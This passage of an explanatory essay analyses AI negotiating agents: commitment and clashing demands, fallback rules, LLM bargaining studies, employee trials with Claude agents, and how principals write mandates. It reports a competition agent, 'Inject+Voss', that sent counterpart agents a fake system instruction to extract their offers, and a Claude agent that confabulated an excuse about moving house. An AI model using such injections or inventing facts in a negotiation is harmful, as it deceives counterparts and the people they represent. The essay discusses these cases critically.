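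Hammond and colleagues warn that agents unable to make credible promises may miss deals that would benefit both sides, while agents that can make them may also make threats or bind themselves by mistake. Their proposed remedies include keeping humans involved and limiting agents' power to commit.

### Renegotiation, communication and fallbacks

The simplest reply to all these theories is that two agents facing a loss can renegotiate. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models bargainers who incur a loss if they back down from their demands. In the model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. Familiarity is represented by ruling out plans that both sides would want to renegotiate, so the result depends on both sides being able to abandon a standoff that harms them.

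Many commitments can be renegotiated, though the strongest ones leave the least room for it. Schelling points out that the seller in his example could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. An AI agent's fixed limit is similarly weak if the principal can change it within minutes. But a counterpart who knows this has less reason to yield, so a principal who wants the bargaining advantage of a fixed limit has a reason to be hard to reach.

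Communication helps most when agents clash by accident. Two agents that prefer different fair divisions could agree to toss a coin, and two that have the same limit in mind could discover it before making final demands. If agents might send commitments before reading each other's, a platform could delay making any commitment binding until both sides have had time to read them. Each may still wait for the other to withdraw. Schelling notes that a party known to be unable to receive messages can have an advantage, because nothing the other side says can deter it.

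The parties can also agree in advance on what happens after a clash, such as an even split set by a mediator. A fallback reduces the harm from each clash but gives agents less reason to avoid one. Suppose a clash between demands of 60 leaves each side with a fallback worth f instead of nothing. The balance point becomes

60(1 − q) + f·q = 40, so q = 20/(60 − f)

If agents whose demands clash each receive a fallback worth 20, half of all agents demand 60, and clashes rise from 11% to 25% of pairs. Everyone still earns 40 on average because the extra clashes cancel the fallback's benefit. If the share of agents demanding 60 stayed at a third, the fallback would raise average earnings by about 2 units. Once the fallback is worth more than 40, every agent does best to demand 60, so everyone receives the fallback.

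A good fallback therefore gives a nearly even split, takes few resources to use, and doesn't depend on the demands. If the rule took the midpoint of the two proposed divisions, an agent could get more by demanding more. For example, if the buyer demands 60 out of 100, a seller who demands 90 would get 65, while one who demands 60 would get 50.

### What 25 models demanded

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) has the largest set of relevant games. It reports 51,906 trials with 25 models and 38 games, including the Nash demand game and Chicken. In Chicken, two players each choose whether to swerve or go straight, and they crash if both go straight. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models could see all the earlier choices.

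Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In cross-play, models demanded between 0.32 and 0.51 of the total on average, and Affonso concludes that these demands are unrelated to how much a model cooperates. A cooperative model may therefore demand no less than an uncooperative one, and a low cooperation rate is not evidence that a model's demands will be incompatible with another agent's.

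The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than one might expect from the number of trials. Only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other. None of them cooperated more than 56.8% of the time, so their demands cannot show how a model that cooperates 70% of the time would bargain. The nine frontier models played only against scripts, with one trial per combination of game and opponent. Affonso also reports that the newest OpenAI models, some of which cooperated least, demanded more than Anthropic's, which is hard to reconcile with there being no relationship between cooperation and demands. The range may also cover alternating offers and a multi-issue negotiation, since he calculates demand ratios for those games too.

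Affonso measures the average demand and its variation within a trial, but does not report how often the demands clashed. Games with the same average demand can have very different clash rates, as these invented ten-round games show.

| Demands by both players | Average demand | Rounds that clash |
|---|---|---|
| 51 in every round | 51 | 100% |
| 60 in round 1, then 50 | 51 | 10% |
| 40 in every round | 40 | 0% |
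| 25 or 55, equally often and independently | 40 | 25% |
| 10 or 54, equally often and independently | 32 | 25% |

The variation within a trial would distinguish some of these cases, but it would not show whether both players made their high demands in the same round. An average over ten rounds can also hide what would happen in a single negotiation. The players who start at 60 learn from one clash and then divide everything evenly, but they would get nothing if they had only one chance to agree.

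The low averages suggest that unclaimed value could be a larger problem than clashes in these games. If two models that demand 32 on average both held to that figure, 36 of every 100 units would go unclaimed. An evaluator should report this loss alongside the clash rate, because instructions that make agents demand less may reduce clashes but leave more value unclaimed.

Affonso also doesn't report how often players crashed in Chicken. Twenty of the 25 models had a risk-taking index below 0.09, meaning that they went straight in fewer than 9% of rounds. Two such models would crash in less than 1% of rounds if they chose independently, but the rate could be higher because both may go straight for the same reason.

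The choices from every round are public, so other researchers can calculate the missing rates. The most useful figure would be the share of first rounds in which two models' demands added up to more than 100, with later rounds reported separately. The study planned five trials for each of the 120 pairs of different models, which gives 600 first rounds if all were completed. That is enough to estimate the overall rate well, but not the rate for each pair. A pair with no clashes in five first rounds could still have a true rate as high as 45%.

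### What games without commitment can show

These games provide little evidence about agents that can bind themselves. A model in the demand game loses at most one round's points when demands clash, has no principal to answer to, and can lower its demand in the next round, which a purchasing agent cannot do once it has signed an irrevocable offer.

In theory, bargaining is also more moderate when commitments are weak. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both players' power to commit falls to zero, every equilibrium approaches a version of Nash's bargaining solution, in which the two sides agree on an efficient division. We should therefore expect few clashes in a game without commitment, even between agents that would clash if they could bind themselves.

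Such games can still provide some inputs to a risk estimate. A model's first demand shows which divisions it treats as normal, and its next demand after a clash shows whether it gives way, repeats itself or asks for more. If two models regularly each open by demanding 60 in a harmless game, they may have incompatible standards, which would matter more if offers were binding.

An evaluator can estimate the risk more accurately by adding a way to commit to the house negotiation. Each agent may lock an offer once, and the software then stops it from accepting anything worse. In one version, the counterpart sees a lock immediately. In a second version, neither agent sees the other's lock until both have had a chance to make one, as with Schelling's letters.

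If each agent locks a $7,000 demand in 30% of negotiations without seeing the other's choice, and the choices are independent, 9% of negotiations will clash. When locks are visible, a sensible agent should almost never lock an incompatible demand after the other has locked one. The difference in clash rates between hidden and visible locks shows how much of the risk comes from committing without seeing the other's choice. Clashes that persist when locks are visible suggest that an agent has misunderstood the rules or would rather lose the deal than accept $3,000.

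The test should also vary the size of the surplus and whether the agent can ask its principal for permission to unlock its offer. Even then, the money and the principal exist only in the prompt. Agents that avoid incompatible demands in this test might take more risks if their principals reward them for winning, or fewer if they control real funds. A company that lets agents sign binding contracts would therefore also need to record how often locked offers are incompatible in actual use.

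## Deciding how firm an agent should be for its principal

A principal who knows how firmly an agent bargains, and how often it fails to reach a deal, still has to decide how firm the agent should be. A firmer offer gains the principal more if the counterpart accepts it, but the counterpart is less likely to do so.

### The best final offer

Suppose a buyer with a limit of $235,000 can make one final offer for the house. The seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $225,000 to $235,000, and the seller accepts any offer that reaches it. An offer of p thousand dollars succeeds with probability (p − 225)/10 and gains the buyer 235 − p, so the buyer's expected gain is

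(235 − p)(p − 225)/10

This is largest at p = 230. From there, adding $100 to the offer costs the buyer $50 on average, because half the time the seller would have accepted the lower offer. It also adds one percentage point to the chance of gaining about $5,000, which is worth $50. Raising the offer therefore increases the buyer's expected gain only up to $230,000.

| Final offer | Chance of a deal | Buyer expects | Seller expects | Both together |
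|---|---|---|---|---|
| $227,000 | 20% | $1,600 | $200 | $1,800 |
| $229,000 | 40% | $2,400 | $800 | $3,200 |
| $230,000 | 50% | $2,500 | $1,250 | $3,750 |
| $231,000 | 60% | $2,400 | $1,800 | $4,200 |
| $233,000 | 80% | $1,600 | $3,200 | $4,800 |
| $235,000 | 100% | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The buyer could meet every one of these sellers' limits, and the possible deals are worth $5,000 on average to the two sides together. The buyer's best offer loses half of those deals and a quarter of their total value, even though the buyer has made no mistake.

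The buyer's expected gain changes little near its peak. Offering $231,000 instead of $230,000 lowers the buyer's expected gain by $100 and raises the seller's by $550. A principal who values a dollar gained by the seller at more than about 18 cents of their own money should therefore prefer the higher offer.

Better information is worth far more than a small change in firmness. If the buyer learns that the seller's limit is at most $229,000, the seller will always accept an offer of $229,000, and the buyer gains $6,000. A company that buys often can estimate its suppliers' acceptance curve from past offers, as an evaluator does for an agent.

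### What else the principal may want

A buyer may care about more than the price of this house. Most of these concerns fit into the same calculation.

| Buyer's situation | Best final offer |
|---|---|
| Cares only about the expected gain | $230,000 |
| Could buy another house and gain $3,000 | $228,500 |
| Would spend $1,000 on further searching if this deal failed | $230,500 |
| Expects $2,000 of future business from the seller after a deal | $231,000 |
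| Values the seller's gain half as much as their own | $231,667 |
| Dislikes risk (values a gain by its square root) | $231,667 |

The last two buyers make the same offer for different reasons. An evaluator who saw only the offer could not tell whether the agent was being generous, cautious or soft, and so could infer little about its loyalty from its firmness without knowing what the principal wanted.

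The principal can treat delay like any other cost if they can put a figure on it. Liang and Xu set patience as a number in the prompt, but a real buyer has to work it out from things like rent and the expiry date of a mortgage offer.

Honesty is different because it limits what the agent may say rather than what it should offer. An agent can decline to reveal its limit without falsely claiming that it is $228,000. The evidence that lying helps is also weaker than it may appear. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* attributes a 10.62 percentage point increase in the deal rate to deception, but that is exactly the average difference between its one-product and several-product markets, both of which allowed deception. With one product, the average deal rate was 78.4% in the ordinary market and 78.6% in the deceptive one.

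### A score fitted to people's choices

Instead of asking each principal about these trade-offs, a developer could learn them from people in general. *MERIT Feedback* showed pairs of negotiation dialogues to 180 people recruited online, who chose the better one in each pair. It then fitted a score for buyers:

score = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

Consumer surplus is the share of the surplus the buyer keeps. Negotiation power is how far the price fell from the seller's first ask, as a fraction of the gap between that ask and the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio is how closely the item bought resembles the one the buyer wanted, measured by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the two. The score matched people's choices better than profit alone did (AUC of 0.80 versus 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

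People care about getting the right item, and a profit measure misses that when several items are on sale. But if an agent buying one house were trained to maximize this score, it would be much too soft. Suppose the seller first asks $240,000 and has a limit of $225,000. A buyer who pays $235,000 gains nothing, yet scores 1.40 out of 3. A failed negotiation appears to score zero, since one agent that closed only 4.9% of its negotiations averaged 0.098.

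In the final-offer example, if the first ask stays the same and the seller's limit is used as the cost, an agent maximising this score would offer about $233,900. Its expected gain would be about $1,000 instead of $2,500. The acquisition ratio double-counts how much the buyer wants the house, because the walk-away point already reflects it. The score also leaves out the relationship, speed, honesty and the seller's gain, and it covers only buyers.

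### When employees told their agents to bargain hard

A principal can ask an agent to be firmer, but this brought little benefit in the one trial with real people and real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded belongings for 69 of the company's employees over one week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices, and how to bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend and bargained in the company's chat software without consulting anyone.

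Anthropic ran the market four times. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, its frontier model at the time, and in the other two each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, sellers received $2.68 more on average with Opus, and buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. People also completed about two more deals with Opus.

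Some employees had asked their agents to bargain hard. One wrote "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Items from the aggressive sellers sold for roughly $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

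Firmness could still be useful despite these results. A high opening demand is part of firmness, so controlling for asking prices leaves out one of the main ways a firm seller can gain. The employees also chose their own instructions, and those with better things to sell may have asked for more. A fairer test would randomly assign the asking price and the bargaining style independently.

The estimate for buyers is imprecise too. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, and the p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. Asking for hard bargaining could therefore have saved buyers more than a stronger model did, although Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more.

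People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

With so few people, the true share who would prefer the Opus results could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. But these employees could compare the results of all four runs, while an ordinary customer sees only one, so has even less chance of noticing a poor deal.

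The company tested its own models on its own staff, who had volunteered and were trading small items with colleagues. The direction of the price result is still credible, because models were randomly assigned in the mixed runs and Zhu and colleagues also found differences between agents. The effect sizes may not carry over to strangers with more at stake.

### Warmth, dominance and the deals that never happen

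A much larger experiment kept the model the same and varied the prompts. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompt-writing competition that Liang and Xu cite and reports 182,812 negotiations. Entrants wrote instructions for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, and each agent negotiated with every other agent over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs.

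Warm agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, which covered several issues, they also created more joint value and gained more for themselves when failed negotiations were included. But among completed deals, warm agents claimed less value and dominant (more assertive) agents claimed more.

The result for completed deals does not prove that warm agents give more away. For example, suppose two agents each negotiate 100 times over the house.

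| | Cold agent | Warm agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deals that both agents reach | 60, worth $5,500 each | 60, worth $5,500 each |
| Deals that only the warm agent reaches | | 30, worth $2,500 each |
| Average gain per deal | $5,500 | $4,500 |
| Average gain per negotiation | $3,300 | $4,050 |

The warm agent looks $1,000 softer per deal because it also closed 30 harder negotiations. It did just as well as the cold agent in every negotiation that the cold agent closed. The average per negotiation is what matters to the principal, and it is the same quantity as the expected gain in the final-offer example. To see whether warmth costs money, an evaluator should compare the two agents on the cases that both closed.

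Some entries show how these traits combine. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away so often that it also struggled to claim value, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get every bit of value from the deal. It closed deals, claimed value and left its counterparts satisfied.

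A principal can therefore ask for friendly wording and a firm price at the same time.

Three features of the competition limit how well its results generalize to other agents. The prompts differed in many ways besides warmth, and nobody assigned warmth at random. The agents had no continuing relationships with their counterparts, where warmth might be worth more or might invite exploitation. GPT-4o-mini was also by far the weakest negotiator in TERMS-Bench, where the frontier models closed nearly all the possible deals, leaving few failures for warmth to prevent.

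Research on people has produced a result similar to the one for dominance. *Being Tough or Being Nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of earlier experiments on bargaining in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Tough strategies led to better economic results, while soft strategies led to better feelings about the negotiation and the other party. These results may overstate the benefits of toughness, because research tasks tend to push people toward agreement, as Schweinsberg and colleagues found. A tough negotiator loses less when the other side is reluctant to leave.

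### Writing the mandate

A mandate is the set of instructions and limits that a principal gives an agent. "Get me a good price" is a poor mandate because it leaves the agent to guess every trade-off in the table of buyers above. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* recommends checking an agent's strategy against people's goals, tolerance for risk and norms of fairness. Its GPT-4o agents could earn as much as people while bargaining differently, so good results alone would not reveal a mismatch between an agent's strategy and what people want.

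The first step is to establish the principal's walk-away point, and the best way to find it is to ask what the principal will do if there is no deal. As the Camry example showed, "What will you do if you don't get this house?" is a better question than "What is your budget?"

Few people can say how much weight they give the seller's gain, but people can choose between specific gambles. The agent could ask the buyer to choose between a 50% chance of gaining $5,000, a 60% chance of $4,000, a 70% chance of $3,000 and an 80% chance of $2,000, which correspond to final offers of $230,000 to $233,000. A buyer who picks the 70% chance gives up $400 of expected gain to make a deal more likely, and is choosing as if a failed deal would cost $4,000.

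The agent then needs to know why the buyer wants it to compromise. If the reason is that the buyer has to move by March, the agent can become firmer when the date slips to June, but a later date doesn't matter if the reason is that the buyer will live next door to the seller's family.

A mandate for this buyer might read as follows.

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Walk-away point | Never offer or accept more than $235,000. Tell me if another suitable house comes up, because this limit may fall. |
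| Opening offer | $226,000 |
| Room for concession | You may agree to any price up to $232,000, but try to pay less. |
| Ask me first | Any price from $232,001 to $235,000, any term other than price, and any decision to end the talks |
| Time | I need an agreement by 1 March. Each week of delay costs me $300. |
| Honesty | You may keep my limit private. Do not invent facts, other houses or deadlines. |
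| The seller | Stay friendly, and point out an obvious mistake instead of exploiting it. |

The mandate should state the opening offer, because agents may not derive it from the principal's priorities and the car deals in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* suggest that it matters a great deal. The mandate should also include the instruction to try to pay less, since an agent may otherwise treat its room for concession as a target.

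*Project Deal* shows what happens without some of these lines. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake it could have avoided by asking him one question. Another, looking for a bike, announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend on the right one. Everyone already knew that each agent had $100, but the post revealed that this one might spend it all on a bike. A third excused a late reply by claiming to have been busy moving into a new home, a detail Anthropic describes as confabulated. Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents without human sign-off.

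Asking the principal first can lose a deal. Suppose the seller will accept $233,000, the buyer needs a day to reply, and there is a 10% chance that someone else buys the house in the meantime. If the buyer would gain $2,000 from the deal, waiting costs an average of $200. Asking is worth that if the buyer might well refuse the price, but not if the buyer would almost certainly accept it. An agent that asks about everything also leaves the principal doing the negotiating, and people who get too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

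Evaluators can use the acceptance test with random final offers to check whether an agent follows its mandate. This agent should accept $231,000, ask about $234,000 and refuse $236,000. They should count each kind of error separately, because needless questions waste time while unauthorised agreements can bind the principal. They should also repeat the test under the kinds of pressure Liu used.

### Loyalty and restraint

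Under the mandate above, the principal decides how much the seller's interests count. Some people think an agent should press its principal's advantage as far as the law allows unless told otherwise. Others think developers or regulators should limit how hard any agent can bargain, for the sake of counterparts and the market.

Those who favour full loyalty start from the principal's inability to check the agent's work. A homeowner hires an agent because she cannot follow every exchange, and the employees with Haiku had trouble recognising a worse result even when they could compare it with a better one. If a developer trained its agents to leave a little money for the other side, she would probably never find out. They also argue that the counterpart usually has an agent too, so limiting only one agent shifts money to the side whose agent is less restrained. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the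 Automated Negotiation* (2025) similarly suggests, based on Zhu and colleagues' results, that people may need to bring the "best" agent.

Advocates of restraint can reply that loyal agents destroy value their own principals would want to keep. In the final-offer example, a market-wide rule that raised every buyer's offer from $230,000 to $231,000 would cost each buyer $100 on average and gain each seller $550. A person equally likely to buy or sell would gain an average of $225 per negotiation. The change requires a rule because no buyer has a reason to make it alone. The case for restraint is stronger when firm agents might make incompatible demands, because each principal who chooses a firmer agent also makes the negotiation more likely to fail for the other side.

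The weak point in this reply is that many principals never switch between buying and selling. A supermarket chain is always the buyer when it deals with its suppliers, so a rule that raises its offers transfers money to them, regardless of its effect on total value. How much the rule should raise offers also depends on the lowest prices sellers will accept, which no developer or regulator knows for every market. And if competing developers agreed on how hard their agents may bargain, the agreement could look a lot like price-fixing.

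Fairness, as well as efficiency, can be a reason for an agent to show restraint. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. They say the principles for doing so should come from fair deliberation in society and include laws and norms as well as ethical standards. They also warn that assistants may give their users abilities that other people lack. For example, a tenant with a weak agent, or none, may sign a worse lease because the landlord has an excellent one, and not realise why.

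The best reply from those who favor loyal agents is that unequal agents are a problem of access. Giving the tenant a better agent helps her directly, while weakening the landlord's agent helps her only if the rule can be enforced and the landlord has no other way to use his advantage. But giving everyone a good agent would not remove the waste, since the buyer in the example already bargains perfectly and half the deals still fail.

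Separating limits on conduct from limits on price resolves much of the disagreement. The competition entry "Inject+Voss" shows why conduct needs limits. It sent other agents a message that looked like a system instruction, telling them to list their offers from the opening one to the best and final, and assuring them that it would not see the answers. It was among the best agents at claiming value, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. A principal who never expects to meet those counterparts again has no reason to mind. The harm falls on the people the other agents represent, so leaving the choice to the principal does not protect them.

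A ban on such tricks, and on invented facts, does little harm to an honest principal and protects that principal's agent from the same treatment. It could also save deals. If a seller with a limit of $232,000 could convince a buyer's agent of that limit, the two could close a deal that would fail at the $230,000 offer.

Price is harder to regulate. A developer that quietly softens every agent's offers takes money from principals who did not agree to it, and the evidence so far doesn't show how much softening would be right. The better default is for the developer to follow the principal's choice on price and tell principals plainly about any limit that it or the law imposes. The developer can still show principals that, near the best offer, a small concession costs them little and gives the other side several times as much. Some will make that concession, though a company buying from thousands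 of small suppliers probably won't. Whether anyone should force such a company to concede is a question about market power that long predates AI agents.
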